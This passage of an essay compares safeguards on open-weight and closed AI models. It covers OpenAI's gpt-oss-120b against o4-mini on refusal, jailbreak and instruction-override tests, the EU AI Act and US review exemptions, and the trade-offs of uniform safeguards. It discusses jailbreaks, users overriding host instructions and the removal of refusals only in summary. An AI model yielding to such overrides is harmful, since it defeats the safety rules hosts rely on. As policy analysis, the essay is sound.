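Both companies use data filtering and refusal training in their open-weight and closed models, but run filters and monitoring only on their own services, as the control explanation predicts. Watermarking also depends on company policy, since only Google watermarks its closed models' text.

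The comparison has a flaw, because companies choose which models to open. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold, but the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both hacking and biology. The closed models may have more safeguards because they are more dangerous.

o4-mini is a fairer comparison because it is about as capable as gpt-oss-120b and came out only four months earlier. OpenAI also judged it to be below the High threshold, but still launched it with a monitor that blocked dangerous biology requests. Greater danger can't fully explain why gpt-oss lacks one.

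OpenAI ran the same safety tests on both models. The first two rows below average its results across categories, and higher scores are safer.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | o4-mini (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder forbidden requests (11 categories) | 88.2% | 82.6% |
| Known jailbreaks (4 categories) | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Keeping the host's instructions secret | 83.2% | 99.3% |
| Obeying the host when the user tries to override it | 78.0% | 91.7% |

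The open-weight model, gpt-oss, refused at least as well as the closed o4-mini, which is evidence against the idea that publishing weights makes a developer careless about refusals. It was worse at following the host's instructions over the user's when the two conflict. OpenAI said it didn't know why, and that hosts could fine-tune the model to reduce this weakness. Without that fine-tuning, a host that writes safety rules into its instructions can rely on them less with gpt-oss than with o4-mini, even though gpt-oss depends more on its hosts for protection.

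Incentives could explain this weakness, since businesses that rely on o4-mini to follow their instructions pay OpenAI, while people who download gpt-oss pay it nothing. But if so, gpt-oss should also be weaker at refusals, and the tests didn't find that. These results come from one pair of models, and Google has not published an equivalent comparison of Gemma and Gemini.

### Rules that treat open models differently

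Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and public information about its design and use, are exempt from the requirements to write technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model.

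This exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Whether or not the weights are public, the developer must then test the model (including under attack), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

gpt-oss-120b probably falls below that threshold. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, the total was

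2.1 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²⁴,

or less than a third of the threshold. A model can therefore be dangerous enough for its own developer to test it at length without being presumed to pose systemic risk.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that it recommends core safety measures for both open-weight and closed models. Because open-weight developers can't easily monitor misuse after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model.

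Critics worry about these arrangements for opposite reasons. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, argues that exemptions for smaller models make the legal burden rise abruptly at the threshold. An open-weight developer that passes it faces uncertain liability for what strangers do with its model, while a closed developer can comply more easily because it controls access. (Brooks used to run public policy at Stability AI, which publishes open-weight models.) Özcan and colleagues fear that closed models will face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open-weight ones face very little.

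The American framework seems closer to what Özcan and colleagues fear. It followed an executive order of June 2026 and sets up voluntary reviews of the hacking risks of advanced models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy, it would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says the exemption covers models from US companies. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check either account against the text.

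Closed developers already worked under closer supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company showed the government its plans before the June launch and, at the government's request, first released the model to a small group of trusted partners. The wider launch followed about two weeks later.

The exemption removes the pre-release review for open-weight models. CAISI can still download and test a model afterward, but by then nobody can reverse the release. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so an exempt model could have abilities that the government had wanted to review in a closed model earlier the same year.

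Mozilla says the US government also debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have ended the difference in safeguards by removing these models from the market, but it would also have removed their benefits.

### Safeguards that perhaps should not spread

Some safeguards that open-weight models lack would do harm if every model had to have them. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. They couldn't do this if every request had to go through a monitored server.

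Privacy is a more common reason to avoid the developer's servers. Brooks points out that a hospital or small business has to trust the provider's promises about its data if it uses a closed service, but can run a model on its own machines without sending the data anywhere. Running a model privately doesn't remove every concern, though. In a survey of 1,411 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge, almost as many as the 27% who named computing costs.

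Researchers need to change models in ways that a safeguard might prevent. They look for hidden flaws in the weights, and some remove refusals to find out what a model could do if misused, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Defenders need help with attack code, as Hugging Face did when its systems were broken into. Local developers also adapt models to languages and jobs that the original company never considered. By August 2025, according to Brooks, people had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Qwen and 140,000 of Llama.

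Brooks would therefore allow powerful open-weight models unless they pose a proven and unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Others can provide some of the protection. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control who gets their products.

This argument was stronger when Brooks made it in August 2025. He wrote then that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Özcan and colleagues also point out that waiting for proof of harm is risky when nobody can withdraw the model that caused it, though they acknowledge that widespread catastrophic misuse had not yet happened.

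Brooks, a prominent defender of open models, would if necessary accept a rule requiring frontier developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and document their decision. He makes no exception for open weights. If the reported exemption is accurate, he would accept more testing of open models than the White House asks for.

A sensible way to decide which safeguards should spread is to ask what legitimate users would lose. Most people lose almost nothing when text about biological weapons is removed from training data, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general knowledge. A model that refused all exploit development would be much less useful to defenders. Monitoring every conversation on a private computer would take away people's privacy, and the people most worth monitoring would be the first to turn it off.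 Uniform testing before release is easier to justify than uniform safeguards, because it leaves users free to do what they like with the models that pass.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Developers quickly adopt safeguards that customers want, and adopt others mainly after new laws or liability | Many developers voluntarily adopt safeguards that make their products less attractive |
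| Control | Filters and monitoring are common on developers' own services and rare elsewhere, in every country | Independent hosts run them as often as developers do |
| Visibility | A safeguard improves after somebody starts publishing comparable scores for it, while untested safeguards don't | Developers ignore the scores, or improve untested safeguards just as much |
| Confounding | Developers with similar money and policies in the same country use the same safeguards, whether or not they publish weights | A company that begins to publish weights drops safeguards it could have kept |

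These predictions differ most clearly for independent hosts. If incentives are the obstacle, a law making hosts pay for harm that a free guard model would have prevented should lead most of them to run one within months, because the software already exists. If a lack of visibility is the obstacle, publishing a ranking of hosts by how well they block dangerous requests should have a similar effect without any new liability. Neither measure would reach people who run models on their own machines. Under the control explanation, only safeguards that developers build into the weights before release would make a difference for them.
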